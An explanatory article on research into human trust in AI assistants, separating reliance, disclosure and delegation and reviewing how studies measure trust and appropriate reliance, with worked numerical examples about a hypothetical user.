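# Reliance, disclosure and delegation as separate dimensions of human trust in AI assistants

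## What researchers mean by trust in an AI assistant

Trust in AI assistants is a subject of research in psychology, philosophy and human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks for its user. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and many report the result as one number. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of how people look for health information, participants rated 11 statements about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a single score for general trust.

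Suppose a user named Nora checks every answer her assistant gives against a second source before acting on it. She tells it about her divorce, including what her husband earns and what her lawyer has advised, but when it offers to email the lawyer, she refuses and writes the email herself. Someone who saw only the fact-checking would say she hardly trusts the assistant, while someone who read the conversation about her divorce would say she trusts it a good deal. Averaging her behaviors would give her the same middling score as a user who checks some answers, mentions a few personal details and occasionally lets the assistant send a message, even though the two behave quite differently.

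### Attitude, intention and behaviour

Two definitions of trust appear in most of this research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about managers and employees, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, in the expectation that the person will do something that matters, whether or not they can be monitored or controlled. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and other automatic equipment, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. AI researchers have adopted this second definition partly because the agent can be a person or a machine.

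Both definitions require that the person has something to lose, but they differ on what kind of thing trust is. Lee and See explain the difference using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, Nora believes the assistant gets dates wrong, so she feels wary of it, intends to check what it tells her, and then checks. Her beliefs or feelings about how the assistant will behave are her trust attitude, which is what Lee and See mean by trust. Her stated willingness to make herself vulnerable, before she has done anything, is her trust intention, which is closer to what Mayer and colleagues mean. Neither is an action, and Mayer and colleagues point out that a person who is only willing to take a risk has not yet risked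 anything.

The distinction matters because people who have the attitude do not always act on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person weighs trust against the risk they see in the situation and acts only if the trust is greater, so the same level of trust can lead to different behaviour when the perceived risk differs. Nora might think rather well of the assistant but still check everything because a custody hearing is at stake. People can also act without trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who cooperates with a coworker he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any betrayal.

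Even the divorce conversation is ambiguous evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in holding that trust involves recognising a risk and accepting it. Luhmann contrasts this with a person who leaves home every morning without a weapon and never considers carrying one. If it has not crossed Nora's mind that anyone else could read the conversation, then on this view she has disclosed a great deal without trusting anybody, and her words would look the same if she had considered the risk and accepted it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, acknowledges the same limit in its records, which show what users say next but mostly don't show their private beliefs or later decisions.

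When researchers don't separate trust as an attitude from trust as a behaviour, their findings can appear to conflict when they may not. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments on whether explaining an AI system's output makes people trust it more. In one, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan measured trust as the percentage of cases in which participants accepted the machine's judgement of whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that explanations raised it. In the other, Hao-Fei Cheng and co-workers used a questionnaire to measure trust in an algorithm for university admissions, and found that explanations made no difference. Both results can be right, because the first experiment measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

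Many questionnaires about trust mix questions like "Do you trust ChatGPT?" with questions like "Is ChatGPT reliable?", according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026). The second question asks for a judgement about the system, which may be a reason for trusting it. Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly, or even that doing so would be desirable.

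### What the person stands to lose

Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". Two of their examples closely resemble Nora's case. A manager may trust a technically gifted employee to do analysis but not to make first contact with an important customer. An employee deciding whether to tell a mentor about past mistakes needs to know whether the mentor is able and honest, and also whether the mentor cares enough to protect the employee from the consequences.

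Reliance is using an assistant's output as a basis for one's own belief or decision. The risk is a wrong decision, as when Nora misses a filing deadline because the assistant gave her the wrong date. Disclosure is giving the assistant information, about oneself or others, that could do harm if someone misused it or passed it on. The risk is exposure, including for Nora's husband, who never agreed to share the information. Delegation is giving the assistant authority to carry out actions, so that the person does not perform each one. The risk is an unwanted action, such as an email to the lawyer that concedes the house.

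The risks also differ in when Nora can prevent them. A wrong date does no damage until she acts on it, so checking protects her, but checking does nothing for the salary figures she has already typed in. With delegation, it depends on the arrangement. If the assistant drafts the email and waits for her approval, she can catch the mistake, but she has handed over much less authority than if it sends the email on its own. Nora's pattern therefore seems fairly sensible, or at least not contradictory. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk, and recommend scoring it in reverse. By that rule, her checking counts against trust in the assistant's answers, but it is little evidence of whether she would confide in the assistant.

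Reliance is easier to judge than disclosure or delegation because an assistant's answer is often plainly right or wrong. Researchers can therefore check, case by case, whether reliance is appropriate, meaning that the person accepts the output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting right ones.

Older research uses the word reliance more broadly. Lee and See use the term inappropriate reliance for the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. By the definitions above, the crew had also delegated, since the system was steering. Delegation to AI assistants has received less attention as a separate topic. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, observes that most trust research concerns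 systems that recommend or inform rather than act. Researchers have studied reliance and disclosure together for longer. In organisational research, Nicole Gillespie's Behavioral Trust Inventory separately measures how willing people are to rely on a colleague and to confide in one.

### The assistant and its provider

Nora's story about her divorce goes to the company behind the assistant as well as to the assistant itself. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that trust in an assistant has two targets, the assistant and its developers. A user may expect each to have competence, the ability to do what the user expects, and alignment, which in their sense means a fit with the user's values and interests. They relate alignment to what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence and integrity.

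Each of these expectations can fail separately. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant trained on posts from a forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses. Its advice would sound compelling but be unsafe, though nobody intended harm. They also imagine a capable holiday-booking assistant whose user is mistaken about the company behind it. The user thinks of the assistant as something like a friend who knows their tastes, but the company designed it to favour airlines and hotels that had paid for privileged access.

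In this account, developers include researchers and states as well as corporations. Manzini and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, since one firm may build a model that another turns into a product. For disclosure, the most important party is the provider, the company that runs the assistant and holds the data users give it. Nora could reasonably think the assistant is bad with dates and its provider is careful with records. If she thought the reverse, she should stop checking the assistant's dates and stop confiding in it. If researchers ask her only whether she trusts "the assistant", she has to guess whether they mean the assistant itself or its provider.

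Manzini and colleagues were all at Google, which makes assistants, when they wrote the paper. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test whether ordinary users distinguish the program from the company. Many may not, in which case the distinction would still matter for whether trust is justified but would be hard to detect in questionnaire answers.

### Whether anyone can trust an AI at all

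Some philosophers would say that Nora cannot trust her assistant, because trust is the wrong word for any relation with a machine. Ferrario (2025) explains in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers have tended to think of trust as reliance plus some extra factor. Ferrario uses Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance, in which to rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. People rely on tides and microwave doors in this sense, and they need not have thought about it.

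Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor might be. Annette Baier held that it was the other party's good will, and others have proposed a commitment or a moral obligation. On most of these accounts, a friend who breaks a promise betrays you, while a microwave that fails only disappoints you. Some therefore argue that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no good will and makes no commitments. This objection is common in AI ethics, and *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces its history.

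Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right about the concept, whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that they do. In one preprint they cite, participants thought it made sense to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Manzini and colleagues add that people may trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who built or tested it. They also point out that reliance, as philosophers describe it, depends on predictable behaviour, which current AI systems often lack.

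Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance. The less effort a person spends on monitoring a system they appropriately rely on, the more they trust it. Researchers can measure trust defined this way, and the definition sensibly implies that Nora, who fact-checks the answers, relies on them with very little trust, if she relies on them at all. But the account covers only the use of an AI system's outputs, so it doesn't apply to the divorce.

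This dispute matters little for measurement. Nora told the assistant about her husband's salary but refused to let it send the email, and a researcher can record both choices and look for their causes without deciding whether either counts as trust. The objection is also weaker when applied to trust in the provider, because the provider consists of people with motives. Some philosophers still prefer the word "confidence" in that case, because a customer who knows nobody at the company has to depend on laws and professional norms.

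### Three kinds of evidence

Whether reliance, disclosure and delegation reflect one underlying quantity is partly an empirical matter, and three kinds of result bear on it.

Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 in England between people's general tendency to trust other humans and their tendency to trust automated technology. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. Squaring it gives the share of variation the measures have in common, here about 20%. The correlations were smaller in samples from Germany and Singapore.

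A correlation of this size could arise in two different ways. The two measures might reflect the same thing, each with a lot of noise. The correlation a researcher observes is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(a × b), where *a* and *b* are the shares of each measure's variation that are not noise. If the true correlation is 1 and both measures are half noise, the researcher will observe about 0.5. Alternatively, the measures might reflect two different things with a common cause. People who use an assistant for hours a day have more chances both to accept its answers and to tell it about their lives, so the two behaviours would correlate even if they had nothing else in common. Researchers cannot tell these situations apart from a moderate correlation alone, or conclude from it that something that changes one behaviour will also change the other.

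Factor analysis uses the correlations among questionnaire items to find groups of items that people answer in similar ways, and treats each group as a sign of an underlying factor. In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024), 27 items about trust in AI fell into two groups. Eighteen items reflected cognition-based trust, which rests on judgements of competence and dependability, and nine reflected affect-based trust, which rests on feelings of care and emotional connection.

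Researchers can also choose the number of factors beforehand and test how well the data fit. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) did this with the trust questionnaire most used in AI research. It has seven items expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Its designers found that answers to the two sets were strongly negatively correlated and concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale. Many later studies have therefore reverse-scored the distrust items and averaged all twelve.

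In the new test, 1,485 people in the United States each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one machine performing well and the other badly. (The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000.) A model with one factor fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, but still not very well. On an index where 0.95 or more counts as good, the one-factor model scored 0.887 and the two-factor model 0.952. On another index, where lower is better and the limit is 0.06, they scored 0.157 and 0.103, both too high. The two-factor model fitted better even though trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, a good deal stronger than the 0.45 above.

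The second factor may partly reflect how the items are worded, because the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, and people may answer negative statements differently whatever the topic. However, trust was associated with positive emotion (0.41) much more strongly than distrust was with its absence (−0.17), which would be unexpected if the two were simple opposites.

Factor analysis can only group the items included in a questionnaire. If there is no question about confiding in an assistant, the analysis can't produce a disclosure factor, however many people respond. Two factors in people's answers also may not correspond to two kinds of behaviour.

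A dissociation is a result in which a cause changes one behaviour and leaves another unchanged. Suppose people tell an assistant less about their private lives after seeing a notice that company staff may read conversations, but accept its answers as often as before. If one quantity called trust drove both behaviours, the notice should have changed both. The same reasoning can distinguish an attitude from a behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and co-workers in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

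A finding of "no change" needs careful interpretation, however, because a study with few participants can easily miss a real change, and a behaviour that nearly everyone already shows has little room to increase. The notice might have reduced reliance slightly, by an amount the experiment was too small to detect. The evidence for separate dimensions is stronger if a second cause produces the reverse pattern, for instance if a run of obvious factual errors makes people accept fewer answers but confide just as much. Each measure has then changed in response to something, so it is much harder to argue that one of them was too crude to register a change.

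## Relying on an assistant's answers

A person relies on an assistant only when its output is a basis for their own belief or decision, so they can use it without relying on it. If the assistant tells Nora that her filing deadline is 14 May, and she puts 14 May in her calendar for that reason, she has relied on it. If she then checks the court's website and enters whatever date it gives, she has used the assistant but relied on the website for the date.

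### Three hard cases

Suppose Nora already believed the deadline was 14 May and asked only to be sure. The assistant agrees, and she enters the date she would have entered anyway, so the answer didn't affect that decision. But if the answer made her certain enough to cancel a call to her lawyer's office, she has relied on the assistant in deciding not to check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less closely.

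Nora's calendar alone would not show whether she had relied on the assistant or on her own memory. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore exclude from their measures of reliance every case in which a person's first answer matches the AI's. That is a sensible rule for measurement, but the person may still have relied on the AI in those cases.

Suppose Nora is outside the courthouse with four minutes to spare. She asks the assistant which form she needs and files the one it names. She has relied on it completely, even if she thought its answer was little better than a guess.

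A requirement to use an assistant at work is harder to classify, because employees can comply with or without relying on its answers. Suppose Nora works for an insurer that makes staff run every claim through an assistant. If she has to obtain its assessment but then decides from the file, she uses the assistant without relying on it. If she has to enter its assessment unless she writes a page of justification, and she enters it to avoid writing the page, she bases her decision on the assessment and so relies on it, even if she believes it is wrong. The company's usage log might look the same in both cases.

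Some experiments put mild pressure on participants to rely on an assistant. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, told participants to complete their tasks with a chatbot, warned that their pay might fall if they didn't take the work seriously, and set time limits tight enough that they would need its help. Their use of the chatbot's answers counts as reliance, but they might have relied on it less if they had been free to ignore it.

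### Responding to alarms and to silence

Researchers who study alarms use the word reliance more narrowly. They distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system signals a problem, from reliance, which is not acting when the system is silent. For example, people comply with a smoke detector when they leave the building because it is sounding, and rely on it when they stay in bed because it is silent.

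In theory, reliance and compliance should be independent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain why in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, drawing on earlier work by Joachim Meyer. Compliance, or acting on an alarm, should depend only on how often alarms are real, while reliance, or relaxing when there is no alarm, should depend only on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance.

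*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, describes an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. One group had no help. The other three had an automated aid that announced aloud any failure it detected. One group's aid was perfect, another's was prone to false alarms and the third's was prone to misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

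Over 80 trials, the aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. Only 56% of its alarms were real, but no failures occurred when it was silent. The aid prone to misses never gave a false alarm but caught 8 of the 40 failures, so only 56% of the trials on which it was silent were free of failures.

Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to real alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41), so their compliance had not fallen. But they controlled the target less well, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge when the aid was silent. False alarms affected both compliance and behaviour during silence. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm. They also controlled the target badly before any alarm had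 sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. They were checking the gauge while the aid was silent, even though they had good reason to trust its silence.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent, but they add that their result can't rule out a single underlying process. A single level of trust would produce the whole pattern if misses lowered it a little, false alarms lowered it a lot, and people started double-checking alarms only when it had fallen a long way.

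Dixon and colleagues also suggest that false alarms may affect both reliance and compliance because people notice them more than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues made the two kinds of error about equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, saw a red or green cue before each one, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. Less accurate red cues still made students rely less on the green ones, while less accurate green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with the red. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, though each comparison involved only about 30 people. The asymmetry itself is also uncertain, because at least one other alarm experiment found that misses slightly reduce compliance.

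A user can act on an assistant's warning or on the absence of one. When Nora asks an assistant to look for mistakes in a draft settlement, she may rewrite a clause because the assistant flagged it, or accept a clause because it didn't. Both count as reliance in the broad sense, since she bases her decision on the assistant's output. If the findings about alarms apply to assistants, one that flags many harmless clauses will make her slower to act on its warnings and more likely to reread the clauses it didn't flag.

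### Weight of advice

Most measures of reliance on AI come from research on human advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which a person receives advice and decides what to do with it. In the common two-step version, the person answers a question, sees the advice and answers again. The simplest measures are the agreement fraction, which is the share of final answers that match the advice, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer.

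When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say Nora thinks her house is worth $400,000. The assistant estimates $500,000, and she revises her figure to $425,000. She has moved $25,000 of the $100,000 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Ignoring the assistant would give 0, and adopting its figure would give 1. If she reacted against it and lowered her figure to $380,000, the weight would be −0.2.

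Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. *Advice Taking When the Stakes Are High* (2025) reports their average weight as 0.39 and compares it with an older estimate of 0.2 to 0.3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a useful way to interpret such figures. If people average their own estimate with the advice according to how precise they think each one is, giving the advice a weight of *w* means treating it as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. A weight of 0.5 means treating the two as equally precise, and 0.39 means treating the advice as about 0.64 times as precise. But people often keep their first estimate or adopt the advice outright, so the average may not describe what any particular person did.

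*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate. The formula is also unstable when the two are close. If the assistant had said $401,000 and Nora had settled on $405,000 because she remembered the new boiler, the weight would be 5.

A bigger limitation is that the weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good. If the house is worth $410,000, Nora's weight of 0.25 was too high, and she would have done better with 0.1. She should have used a weight of 0.8 if it is worth $480,000.

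### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios that take account of whether the AI's advice is correct. Both use only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the right one after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with the right answer keep it after receiving wrong advice. Both range from 0 to 1, and a person who always followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice in these cases would score 1 on each.

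The invented figures below show why the ratios are useful. Nora and a second user, Omar, each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, see the assistant's answers, and then answer again. The assistant is right on 70 questions, and each user's first answer is right on 60.

| First answer | Assistant's answer | Questions | Nora ends with the assistant's answer | Omar ends with the assistant's answer |
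|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 27 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 3 | 12 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **80** | **80** |

Both users end with the assistant's answer 80 times and switch in 30 of their 50 disagreements, so they have the same agreement and switch fractions. But Nora's relative AI reliance is 27/30 (90%) and her relative self-reliance is 17/20 (85%), while Omar's are 18/30 (60%) and 8/20 (40%). Nora finishes with 84 right answers, more than she or the assistant got alone. Omar finishes with 66, fewer than if he had copied the assistant every time.

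*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who accepts 7 of an AI's 10 recommendations, when 7 of the 10 are right. Depending on which ones they accept, the person could end with anywhere from 4 to 10 right answers. If they accepted recommendations at random, they would get 5.8 right on average.

A high score on one of these ratios proves little by itself. Omar switches 60% of the time whether the assistant is right or wrong, so he can't tell good advice from bad. Someone equally undiscerning who switched only 10% of the time would score 90% on relative self-reliance.

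Schemmer and colleagues introduced the ratios in an experiment where about 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right half the time. For some of them, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer. Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. People therefore followed wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but participants seem to have usually kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

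With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 69%. People therefore accepted correct advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, which is better evidence of discernment. However, the rise was only just statistically significant, and each person's ratios were calculated from at most eight reviews.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which adapts the ratios to language models, reduces this comparison to a single number by dividing the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of giving in to wrong advice. For the hotel reviews, the result is about 1.05 without highlighting and 1.27 with it. Omar scores 1 and Nora scores 6. However, a user who accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice gets the same score as one who accepts 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice.

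Explanations can also move the ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, and the fall in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1 to 25 percentage points. A single score can hide this kind of trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on the acceptance of right advice did not differ measurably from their effect on the acceptance of wrong advice. If most advice is right, people can raise the overall rate by accepting more advice of both kinds, without getting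 better at telling them apart.

### Current practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance and 8 underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance, 8 the agreement fraction, 8 the switch fraction and only one the weight of advice. Measurement across the field is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

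Even studies that all report overreliance may not be comparable, because they can calculate it differently. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view in which accepting any wrong advice is overreliance. By that definition, Omar overrelied in 22 of the 30 cases where the assistant was wrong, or 73%. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude the 10 cases in which he had made the same mistake himself, leaving 12 out of 20, or 60%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides those 12 cases by all 50 disagreements, which gives 24%.

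Twenty of the 22 experiments used, at least in part, a two-step procedure in which participants first answered independently. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may become attached to an answer once they have committed to it. Asking for a first answer might therefore reduce the reliance that researchers are trying to measure. The participants were mostly crowd workers answering questions with fixed answers, often on subjects outside their expertise. Raees and Papangelis say that measures of reliance on generative AI, which includes chat assistants, have received very little study.

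### Open conversation

Nora doesn't write down her own plan before asking her assistant how to divide the school holidays in a custody proposal. She objects to part of the answer, asks for another version and copies two paragraphs into her draft. Researchers can't calculate a switch fraction, a weight of advice or either of Schemmer's ratios from this conversation, because each requires her own initial answer. They could try to calculate an agreement fraction by comparing her draft with the assistant's suggestions, but they wouldn't know which parts she would have written anyway.

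One solution is to control whether the assistant is right. Liu and colleagues planted plausible errors in a chatbot's responses while 77 people ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and copying, then checked the finished work for the errors, so participants did not have to give a first answer before seeing the chatbot's. Those who overrelied more were more likely to skip reading the task and paste in whole sections. Some asked the chatbot about an error and then accepted it anyway, so a sceptical follow-up question in a transcript does not mean that the user rejected the answer. This method measures only overreliance, so a participant who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would get a perfect score.

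Researchers can also record whether people check an assistant's answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) randomised whether a chatbot's answers were right and logged the web addresses participants visited afterwards. This method doesn't need a first answer either, but it misses people who check by asking a friend. It also can't distinguish a user who accepts an answer without checking from one who ignores it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that checking is often a routine. If so, Nora's fact-checking might reflect a habit she picked up at work more than doubt about a particular answer.

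Other studies ask people directly, as *Is That Clear?* (2026) did when it measured reliance as willingness to use a chatbot's response unchanged. This measure is closer to a trust intention than to reliance, and it counts a user as unwilling if they would adopt nearly all of the response but fix one sentence.

Partial adoption of this kind is common in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who agrees with an assistant's argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on it. They suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text remains in the user's final draft, by counting edits or comparing meaning sentence by sentence. This would detect Nora's two pasted paragraphs. It would miss the influence of a suggestion she rejected, even though it made her think of holidays as something to trade. It would also count sentences she had already planned to write.

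Advice about holidays may also have no single right answer, so a researcher can't say whether Nora should have accepted it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome in such cases. A user who relies on the assistant has relied appropriately if they get the result they wanted, and has overrelied if they don't. But good advice sometimes turns out badly. If Nora follows a fair and sensible suggestion and her husband rejects it out of spite, she has overrelied by this definition. Averaging over many users would reduce the effect of luck, but researchers might have to wait months for the outcomes and would still need to know which users had followed the advice.

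## Why reported trust predicts reliance poorly

Reliance is hard to observe in conversation, so researchers may prefer to ask people how much they trust an assistant and infer their reliance from the answer. That only works if trust and reliance are closely related. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on automation to check this in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They use "dependence" to mean acting on a machine's recommendations or choosing to use it, which covers both reliance and compliance in the alarm researchers' sense. They conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

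### The automation studies

The detailed figures come from a dissertation completed a year earlier, Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023). Patton searched Google Scholar and the main human factors journal and conference proceedings, keeping peer-reviewed papers that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence by what people did. Papers that reported only people's accuracy were excluded.

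The dissertation lists 25 correlations between trust and dependence, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, with an average of 0.15. Trust therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence. At that correlation, a person with above-average trust has roughly a 55% chance of above-average dependence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The highest correlation, 0.71, came from an experiment with six people. A single paper supplied about half of all the participants, and excluding it lowers the participant-weighted average from 0.16 to 0.10.

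Patton treated monitoring the automation as a separate behaviour. In studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but this average comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants.

Trust and dependence can rise together within each person even when their correlation across people is low. Nora may trust her assistant less than Omar trusts his but rely on it more, and an upgrade may still increase both trust and reliance for each of them. Patton and Wickens therefore looked separately at experiments that changed how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability increased both trust ratings and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. For example, if an upgrade raised users' average trust by 20 points out of 100,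 they might accept the assistant's advice only 10 percentage points more often.

That ratio is probably not constant, because it depends on how researchers convert a questionnaire rating into the same units as a percentage of decisions. At least one experiment also produced nearly the opposite result. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people used an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Dependence rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but trust did not differ between the groups. People may sometimes adjust their decisions before they revise their general opinion of a machine.

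### Reported trust and reliance on AI

The relationship is somewhat stronger in experiments with AI advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to imagine that they worked in a university's student support office. Participants read the records of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI that was wrong about four of them. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others made their own prediction first and could change it after seeing the AI's. About half of each group also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. Participants did not learn during the task whether their predictions were right, and they all filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

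Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI. Among those who decided first, it had the same correlation with how often they switched when the AI disagreed with them.

Participants who made their own decision first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions, although earlier researchers had hoped this would make people more careful. Deciding first had no significant effect of its own on reported trust. Participants who said they knew more about the subject reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more.

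Neither half of this apparent two-way dissociation is conclusive, though a clear one would be good evidence that trust and reliance are separate. Averaged over all participants, trust was slightly higher among those who decided first (3.27 against 3.17 on a five-point scale), and an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference that small. Spillner and colleagues also didn't control how much participants knew, so something else about the more knowledgeable people could explain their higher trust.

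Among people who decided first, trust averaged 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who didn't, it averaged 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Explanations had no detectable effect on reliance, whether or not people decided first. A researcher who measured only trust might have concluded that explanations work well as long as people decide first.

The relationship between trust and reliance is similarly weak among professionals. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance (a correlation of about 0.24). Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its correct advice, but also less likely to keep their own correct answer when its advice was wrong. The relationship was stronger in *Show me the evidence*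 (2026), where people checked factual claims with an AI's help and trust explained 18% of the variation in whether they followed its advice (a correlation of 0.425).

People can also trust one source more but use another more. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students considered teaching assistants and instructors more credible than AI, which they criticised for making things up and being bad at mathematics. Yet they said they avoided asking the humans and often used the AI.

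Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and Pal and colleagues asked about reliance rather than observing it. In some cases, the students may also have used AI without relying on its answers. One said he used AI more than he probably should because he could check it privately. The interviews are therefore better evidence of whom students ask than of whose answers they accept.

### What else affects reliance

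A trust rating measures only a person's opinion of the assistant, but relying on the assistant means choosing it over alternatives such as their own judgement, a second source or another person. Reliance can therefore change when the alternatives do, even if that opinion stays the same.

Self-confidence is the best-studied example. In one of Patton's experiments, 86 people steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of the other ships was following them. They could turn on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. They turned it on 45% of the time when there were two other ships and 78% of the time when there were fifteen. Among people who rated both versions, average trust in the aid was almost identical (3.20 and 3.21), but confidence in doing the task alone fell from 3.31 to 2.43.

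Across the whole experiment, use of the aid had a correlation of 0.12 with trust and −0.28 with self-confidence. Trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use, which explains only about 10% of the variation in use.

Self-confidence is also different from skill. In an earlier version of the ship task, how well people did without the aid was almost uncorrelated (0.007) with how often they turned it on. Some participants kept it off even though they were right less than 20% of the time without it.

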